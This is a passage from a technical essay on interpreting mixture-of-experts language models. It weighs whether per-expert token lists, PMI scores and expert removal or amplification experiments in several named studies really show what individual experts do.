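The developers also printed lists from layer 7, about halfway through the model, and these are as clear as any from a first layer. Expert 37's list includes "Sunday", "Olympic" and "Christmas", expert 43's includes "Armenian", "Iraq" and "Lebanon", and expert 3's includes "brother", "daughter" and "husband". The developers left out token types with fewer than ten occurrences. With 64 experts and even loads, an expert would be the first choice for a token only 1.6% of the time, so luck cannot explain why all the counted occurrences of "Sunday" went to one expert. Repeats within documents might explain part of it. The developers printed lists for only ten experts,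 so readers don't know what the other 54 look like.

The layer averages should be interpreted more cautiously because vocabulary specialisation doesn't divide by the expert's load. It can rise just because a few experts are chosen first more often. Repeating the comparison with PMI would show whether tokens had become better predictors of the expert chosen.

Part of the disagreement with other studies comes from whether the count records the current token (the input version) or the next one (the output version). In OLMoE's later layers, specialisation was stronger for predicted tokens than for input tokens. This makes sense because the hidden state starts as a representation of the current token and has to become a basis for predicting the next one.

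An expert's list can show no pattern when PMI is computed on input tokens but a clear one when it is computed on the tokens the model is about to predict. Suppose an expert with a load of 12.5% receives 125 of the 1,000 occurrences of "of". That share equals its load, so the PMI of "of" is zero. But those 125 include all 40 positions where the model is about to predict "Iran". If the model predicts "Iran" nowhere else, the output version gives "Iran" the maximum score of 3 bits. Herbst and colleagues' role-playing expert is a real example, since it receives ordinary connectives and promotes words such as "dungeon".

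The predicted token is usually a better choice for this purpose than the token that actually follows. If the model did not predict the token that follows, nothing in the hidden state could have led the router to select experts for it.

A predicted token can also score highly for an expert because of the input token that precedes it. In OLMoE, "hood" tops Expert 3's output list, probably because the expert receives the first half of words like "brotherhood" and "motherhood". To test whether the prediction itself matters, a researcher can hold the input type fixed and check whether the choice of expert still depends on the predicted token. In the notation of the chain rule, this dependence is I(E;Y|X), where Y is the predicted token.

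In gpt-oss-20b, token lists already predict routing poorly in early layers, so their usefulness hardly changes with depth. Lasy and colleagues predicted routing from each expert's 100 most frequent tokens in five of the 24 layers. The F1 score was 0.295 at layer 4, 0.278 at layer 12 and 0.315 at layer 20, compared with 0.26 for always predicting yes. Using pairs of adjacent tokens instead raised these scores by at most 0.02. Although the lists used raw counts, the lack of a decline suggests that if they do lose their pattern in this model, they lose most of it before layer 4.

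The routing scores that Herbst and colleagues calculated for OLMoE are highest in the middle layers, so they follow neither trend. Together, these results show that token lists do not always get worse with each layer, and that the pattern depends on the model and the kind of text. Averaging may have degraded the 2022 lists more than it degrades lists from current decoder-only models, because the 2022 lists came from an encoder. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* reports that routing is more sensitive to context in encoders.

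### Units smaller and larger than an expert

A list can also look patternless because it combines several patterns. In the deepest layers that Lasy and colleagues tested, the features that best predicted an expert's selection fell into about 11 clusters of meaning. If an expert's tokens came equally from 11 themes, a list of five would contain words from about four of them on average. "Cinnamon" next to a programming directive looks like noise, even if the expert reliably receives both. Longer lists that group similar tokens together would make such an expert's themes easier to see.

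Load balancing within small batches may encourage these mixtures, as Lasy and colleagues argue, because every expert then has to handle part of every subject. OpenAI has not disclosed the batch size for gpt-oss.

If an expert has several roles, smaller parts of it might have only one. Zhou and colleagues selected the most important neurons for each domain and asked whether routing alone could explain the differences between the selections. When the router uses an expert more heavily in one domain, it scales up all of that expert's neurons by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. If routing alone explained the differences, then for any two domains, the neurons selected from that expert for one domain would include all those selected for the other.

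The real overlap between domains was well below what this predicts in all 24 combinations of model and selection size. Using different documents also lowers overlap, but two sets from the same domain still shared 51 to 76% of their selected neurons, far more than sets from two different domains did. So an expert uses partly different neurons for different subjects, and a token list for the whole expert adds these together.

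*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* splits each hidden state into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't. In all six models tested, information about token identity, language and position was mostly in the part that doesn't affect routing. The part that does affect routing contained almost none of this information in the middle layers, and more in the first and last layers.

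That would explain why the lists lose their pattern in the middle layers, but the comparison is uneven, because the few directions a router uses would hold less of almost any kind of information than the thousands that remain. A comparison with an equal number of random directions would be better. It would show whether the router's directions hold unusually little information about token identity or are just few in number.

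The part of the hidden state that drives routing also changes from one layer to the next. The part used in one layer predicted that layer's first-choice expert with about 99% accuracy, but the next layer's with only about 35%. The rest of the hidden state predicted the next layer's choice with 65 to 75% accuracy. Each layer seems to sort tokens by a different criterion, so a single layer's list covers only one of many coarse divisions.

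The paper combines these divisions by grouping tokens that had the same first-choice expert in each of nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon follows a visibly different path through the experts depending on whether it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes or marks a type in Python.

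Tokens that share a path are bound to show some coherence, because nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths and tokens must be similar at every layer to follow the same one. The paper's own comparison supports this reservation. It clustered tokens over the same layers by the part of the hidden state that drives routing, by the remaining part, and by the whole, and an automatic rater judged at least 95% of the clusters interpretable in each case.

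The clusters differed in how varied their words were. Ten tokens from a cluster included 4.3 different types on average when the clustering used the part that drives routing, compared with 1.1 for the other part and 1.4 for the whole. Clusters based on the other part or the whole mostly repeat one word. Those based on the part that drives routing group different words with a similar function, which is better evidence for paths than coherence alone. PMI between tokens and paths is easy to define, but most paths would occur too rarely for reliable counts.

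Taken together, expert choices still carry information about token identity. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* recovers 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the choices in all 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b, or 63.1% when only a token's own choices are available. These figures don't show which layers the information comes from, and the first few might supply most of it. Expert choices around layer 11 shared relatively little information with those in early or late layers, another sign that the middle layers sort tokens differently.

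### Evidence that separates the explanations

Each explanation for a blank list predicts different results from further tests.

| Explanation | What further tests should find |
|---|---|
| The expert does not specialise | On new text, no property of the token or its context predicts the expert's selection better than its load does, and exchanging it with another expert does no harm |
| The list uses the wrong variable | With the token fixed, something else, such as word sense, language or the predicted token, predicts the selection |
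| The expert is the wrong unit | The expert's inputs fall into unrelated groups, while neurons or paths separate them better than equally fine divisions made in other ways |

A complete lack of specialisation is the least likely general explanation. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* found that shuffling the experts' places harmed performance in every layer tested. Lasy and colleagues used feature-based labels to predict routing in gpt-oss-20b, with an F1 of at least 0.448 in all five layers they tested. The clearest exception is the last layers of gpt-oss-20b when it processes prompts, but the experts neglected there become important when the model answers.

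There is good evidence that token lists often use the wrong variable. But Olson and colleagues found only a small effect of word sense, so word sense cannot fully account for what the lists miss. The predicted token is probably a better candidate in late layers, at least in OLMoE.

A researcher could settle much of this for a given model by recording the chosen expert (E), input token (X), predicted token (Y) and a context label (C) at every position, then calculating I(E;X), I(E;Y|X) and I(E;C|X) for each layer. Finer variables always seem to add information because they divide the text into smaller cells, where chance differences are larger. Recalculating after shuffling the predictions or context labels among occurrences of the same token type, while keeping repeats within a document together, gives the amount to subtract. If the first term falls with depth while the second rises, the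 choice of expert has come to depend less on the current token and more on the next one. If all three are close to zero in a layer where swapping experts still harms the model's performance, the researcher has either chosen the wrong context or needs to look at neurons and paths.

A list can also use both the wrong variable and the wrong unit. For example, an expert might receive positions just before place names in news reports and positions inside Python loops. Counting by predicted token would recover the first role, but the list would still mix the two roles.

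## Whether a token list shows what an expert does

If an expert's PMI list contains only place names and replicates on new text, it shows that the router selects this expert for place names more often than its load predicts. It doesn't show how much the expert adds to the layer's output there, or whether the model would predict worse without it.

### Selection, contribution and dependence

For an expert i and a hidden state h, these facts correspond to three quantities:

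$$\underbrace{i\in S(h)}_{\text{selection}},\qquad \underbrace{g_i(h)\,\|F_i(h)\|}_{\text{contribution}},\qquad \underbrace{\Delta L_i=L^{(-i)}-L}_{\text{dependence}}$$

L is the prediction loss at that position, and L^(−i) is the loss after removing the expert. PMI depends only on whether the router selects an expert, so an expert with a tiny gating weight counts as much as the router's top-ranked expert.

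We can measure an expert's contribution during an ordinary run of the model, but measuring the model's dependence on it requires an intervention, and the result depends on how the expert is removed. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) sets the expert's output to zero and leaves the other experts unchanged. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) shares the removed expert's gating weight among the remaining experts, to find those that matter on difficult tokens even though the router rarely favours them. Researchers studying the Swahili experts in Qwen3 instead barred the expert from selection, so that the next in line took its place.

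Engmann and colleagues tested whether statistics of expert use predict how much a model depends on an expert. At 200 positions in each of five layers of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they ranked the selected experts by one of four statistics: load, average gating weight, and the average size and variability of the expert's activations. They then compared the damage from removing the highest-ranked with the damage from removing the lowest-ranked. None of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer predicted the damage reliably. Even the gating weight at the position itself did so only in OLMoE's last layer. The test may have been too small to detect small effects, and it did not include PMI. PMI might predict the damage better because it takes the token into account, but it ignores the expert's output.

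### Two "cognitive experts"

The most ambitious inference from PMI to function is in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*. Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for "cognitive experts", which would direct a model's reasoning whatever the subject. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which write out their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before they answer. The team wanted experts associated with starting to reason rather than stopping or changing course, so it combined three nPMI scores:

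$$\text{score}(e)=\text{nPMI}(\text{opening},e)-\text{nPMI}(\text{closing},e)-\text{nPMI}(\text{Alternatively},e)$$

The last term is for the word "Alternatively", which often introduces a new approach to a problem. The team recorded R1's routing on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and ranked the experts across all layers. Expert 182 in layer 39 came first and expert 126 in layer 29 second. The same two led the ranking for physics questions, but the top five for biology and the top five for mathematics shared no experts.

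The team then amplified the leading experts by multiplying their gating weights by a constant whenever the router selected them, and left the other weights unchanged. It tried nine multipliers, from 2 to 512, on one to five experts, and settled on two experts and a multiplier of 64. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for a single answer to each problem and then averaged over 16 answers.

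| Model and test | One answer, unmodified | One answer, amplified | 16 answers, unmodified | 16 answers, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 82.1 |

As a control, the team amplified two random experts in R1 on AIME 2024. Accuracy was 66.7% with a multiplier of 64 and between 63.3% and 76.7% with other multipliers, so the chosen pair did better. But the team doesn't report this control for AIME 2025, and a random pair may have little effect because the router rarely selects it. A fairer comparison would use random pairs that the router selects about as often as the chosen pair.

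The Qwen results come from expert 47 in layer 70 and expert 115 in layer 23. The paper's appendix lists different mathematics experts for Qwen, and the list is identical to the one for R1. It includes expert number 182, but Qwen3-235B has only 128 experts per layer. Readers therefore can't use the list to check how the team chose the two experts.

### How far the gains support the inference

Each test has 30 problems, so R1's ten-point gain on AIME 2024 means 25 correct answers instead of 22. Even if amplification fixed three problems and spoiled none, chance alone would make all three changes improvements one time in eight. The team also picked this setting from 45 it had tried on the same problems. With two experts, accuracy was 70.0%, 83.3% and 73.3% at multipliers of 2, 4 and 8, which looks more like noise than an effect of the multiplier's size.

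AIME 2025 is a better test because the team didn't tune on it. R1 solved three more problems there and Qwen two more, but both gains disappeared when the team averaged 16 answers. The team suggests that random sampling dilutes the effect, and that the method helps when a model always takes its most likely next token. But unmodified Qwen averaged 82.7% with sampling, well above the amplified version's 73.3% in a single run. Prompting R1 to finish every idea and skip no steps also brought it to 73.3% on AIME 2025, without changing any expert.

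The gain also depends on not rescaling the weights after one is multiplied. R1's gating weights normally add up to 1. If all eight were equal, a multiplier of 64 would raise one weight from 0.125 to 8, making the layer's output far larger than usual. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 would give that expert 0.90 and each of the others 0.014. With this rescaling, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 63.3%, the same as for the unmodified model. The gain is weak evidence of what the experts normally do, because it appears only with weights R1 never uses by itself.

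The token association has problems too. The opening marker occurs once per answer, always straight after the chat formatting. The router could be responding to the marker, its position or the formatting, and nPMI can't distinguish between these. A researcher could test which it is by putting a different token in that position, or by placing the marker later in a text. The 30 occurrences also have such similar contexts that they amount to little more than one independent observation.

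The two subtracted terms can outweigh the first. R1's answers averaged 9,219 tokens, so an expert with an even load that receives every opening marker has an nPMI of only 0.38 with that marker. If it never receives the other two tokens, its nPMI with each is −1, and subtracting these contributes 2 of its total score of 2.38. An expert that receives none of the three tokens would score 1, which is higher than the 0 for an expert that receives all three at its usual rate.

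An expert with an even load would also be active at about 290 positions in an average answer, only one of which holds the opening marker. Amplification applies to all of these positions, so even a real gain in accuracy could come from ones that the score does not cover.

In *Ban&Pick*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran the method on two Qwen models. Over five runs of AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 84.7 to 86.7% in Qwen3-235B and from 80.7 to 83.3% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. These gains are three and four extra correct answers out of 150. Both models also improved on the other five benchmarks, by 0.1 to 2.0 points. Gains in all twelve comparisons suggest a small real effect, but the team didn't test R1 or amplify random experts for comparison. A small gain in accuracy is also only weak evidence that these experts direct reasoning.

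### Clear tokens, little effect

The same paper compares token preferences with dependence more directly. It presents word clouds for three heavily used experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Expert 95 in layer 16 mostly receives digits, operators and mathematical terms. Expert 91 in layer 29 receives programming tokens and processes 66.9% of all tokens in code tasks. Expert 48 in layer 4 is heavily used in every kind of task.

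The team then tested the model on 1,000 mathematics questions, removing one at a time the experts it used at least six times as often as average on mathematics tasks. Most removals hardly changed the model's predictions, but a few changed them a lot. Similar tests for code and general reasoning brought the number of influential experts to eight, and none of the three experts with word clouds is among them. These tests measured only the effect on the first token of the answer, so an expert for digits could still matter while the model is calculating.

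Single experts can have large effects on particular prompts. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, removing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Claims about an expert's function need this kind of evidence, although this example is the largest effect reported and comes from one prompt.

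### Attribution without intervention

Herbst and colleagues used a trigger-and-target test to measure both the selection and the contribution of experts from layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. One sentence for the role-playing expert was "The boss has a high resistance to physical", with "damage" as the target word.

The team ranked the experts in a layer by direct logit attribution, which measures how much each expert adds directly to the target word's score. The method treats the model's final normalisation as approximately linear and multiplies the expert's weighted output by the target word's column in the final matrix. The labelled experts usually ranked in the top eight by this measure.

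The paper calls this causal attribution, but the researchers didn't remove or change any expert. The measure misses whatever later layers do with an expert's output, which matters most for layer 4 of a 16-layer model. It also can't show whether the expert's contribution was necessary. If other components had already given "damage" a much higher score than every other word, removing the expert would make almost no difference.

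In the control sentences, the router did not select the expert 80% of the time. Because the router does not select an average OLMoE expert at 87.5% of positions, the 80% figure is evidence for the labels only when compared with the figure for the expert's own sentences. The test supports using the labels to predict when the router selects the expert and what the expert contributes directly, but it does not establish whether the model depends on the expert.

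### Domain experts and driver experts

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared token associations with the effects of an intervention. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on television dialogue labelled for emotion, on MMLU and on school mathematics. Their "domain experts" are the ones the router selects often and with certainty in a given domain. To find "driver experts", they shifted the router scores by a fixed amount and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

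| Domain | Tokens of domain experts | Tokens of driver experts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion in dialogue | dumped, fossil, hot, clean, food | dumped, crazy, panic, jealous, theory |
| MMLU | revolution, hypertension, treaty | what, how, because, therefore |
| Mathematics | average, multiple, percent, sum | sum, minimum, average, maximum |

On MMLU, domain experts are clearly associated with subject vocabulary and driver experts with question words and connectives, but in mathematics the two lists share half their tokens. The team also found that tokens near the start of a sentence were more likely to activate driver experts. English questions often begin with "what" or "how", so the driver experts' MMLU list may partly reflect position, as with the opening marker in R1.

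Neither measure isolates what an expert does. The domain score multiplies how often the router selects an expert by one minus an entropy term, −p ln p, where p is the gating weight. This term is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. An expert that is always selected would score 0.91 with a weight of 0.9 and 0.92 with a weight of 0.02, so a domain expert may contribute almost nothing. The other measure is based on shifting one expert's router score, which also changes the other experts' weights and can stop one of them from being selected, so the resulting change in the prediction can't be credited to a single expert.

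Hu and colleagues then multiplied each group's router scores by numbers such as 1.2 or 0.8. Lowering the driver experts' scores cut DeepSeekMoE's accuracy in mathematics from 84.6% to 75.8%, while lowering the domain experts' scores cut it only to 81.3%. But for all three models, the paper gives the same mathematics results, to four digits, whichever group's scores were raised. Since lowering the two groups' scores had different effects, the table probably contains an error. The team also reports no comparison with experts chosen at random or with experts used equally often.

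### When one expert seems to be enough

A model can select several experts and still rely mainly on one. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeekMoE, which selects six of 64 experts for each token. At each layer, they added only the top-weighted expert's output to the incoming hidden state and compared the result with the sum using all six experts. The cosine similarity was as high as 0.95 in some layers. Using only the top expert raised perplexity by about 5%.

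The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks because both vectors contain the same incoming hidden state. If that state has length 10, and two updates of length 3 are at right angles to it and to each other, the sums have a cosine similarity of 0.92 even though the updates have nothing in common. The perplexity result is better evidence because it comes from an intervention. But the top expert changes from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that a layer could keep one expert and delete the rest. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model that uses only the lowest-weighted expert, or none of the routed experts.

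Engmann and colleagues ran a similar test in OLMoE. In one layer at a time, they removed the seven highest-weighted of the eight selected experts, leaving only the lowest-weighted one. In the five early and middle layers tested, the average rise in loss was at most 0.083 nats, or about 9% in perplexity. In the last layer, the average rise was 0.43 nats but the median was below 0.02, so a minority of positions accounted for most of the increase. If the lowest-weighted expert does nearly as well as all eight, a top expert's success when used alone doesn't show that it is uniquely suited to the token.

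This redundancy has limits when every layer loses experts at once. *Ban&Pick* found that Qwen3-30B-A3B's performance collapsed with fewer than three experts per layer.

Where the first choice does most of the work, counting only first choices would bring PMI closer to contribution.

### Forcing the experts that a concept's words use

If the tokens an expert receives reveal its function, making the model use that expert should push its output towards related words. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested this in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For religion, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model and found the expert that the router most often ranked first in each layer. They then raised those experts' router scores in layers 16 to 31 while the model continued 60 neutral prompts.

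To rule out simple repetition, the team chose the experts using Chinese words and measured the probability of English ones. Forcing these experts made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as forcing random experts did. Forcing experts with a similar load or output size didn't reproduce the effect. For religion, then, the token association predicted what the experts promote.

Among the nine concepts tested, forcing a concept's experts also had a strong effect for money and a weak one for law, but no reliable effect for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. Forcing the nature experts made religious words more likely and nature words less likely.

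The effect also depended on the gating weight. A first-choice expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, but the forced experts had about 0.96. With the weight set to 0.42, the religion experts still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125 they had no effect, although they were still among the selected experts.

Even the strong effects hardly changed the generated text. The probability of religious words remained below 1%, and forcing the money experts didn't make the model write about money. Forcing formatting experts changed the text much more. When the team forced the experts that handle colons in clock times at a colon in Python code, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%. Forcing them for only the first four tokens raised it to 60%, probably because each digit makes another more likely.

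### What to add to the list

Before claiming that an expert handles place names, a researcher should record its gating weight and the length of its output vector at the listed tokens, along with the words that the output promotes. If the output is close to zero at those tokens, the list describes little more than the router's behaviour. The researcher should also state which predictions the expert improves, because the list doesn't show this. At "Jesolo", for instance, the expert might help the model predict a country name or just a comma.

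The next step is to remove the expert, but the obvious comparison is misleading. Removing an expert has no direct effect at positions where the router didn't select it. Comparing place names with all other tokens will therefore make any expert look specialised in whatever it receives. The comparison should use only positions where the router selects the expert, and should include a control expert c, also selected there, with a similar contribution:

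$$\big(\Delta L_{e}^{\text{listed}}-\Delta L_{e}^{\text{other}}\big)-\big(\Delta L_{c}^{\text{listed}}-\Delta L_{c}^{\text{other}}\big)$$

Each term is the average rise in loss, at either listed tokens or other tokens, after removing one of the two experts. A clearly positive result on new text would mean that the model depends more on this expert than on a comparable one for this expert's listed tokens.

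Steering experiments need similar controls. For example, *Routes of Reasoning* compares suppressing 200 experts associated with planning with suppressing 200 random ones. The comparison would be stricter if the random experts matched the planning experts in load and contribution. Researchers should also choose the settings on problems not used in the test, collect several answers to each problem and keep the gating weights within the model's normal range.

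The model may depend on an expert's function even if removing that expert alone changes nothing, because other experts can compensate. Removing experts with similar token lists together would show whether the model depends on them as a group.
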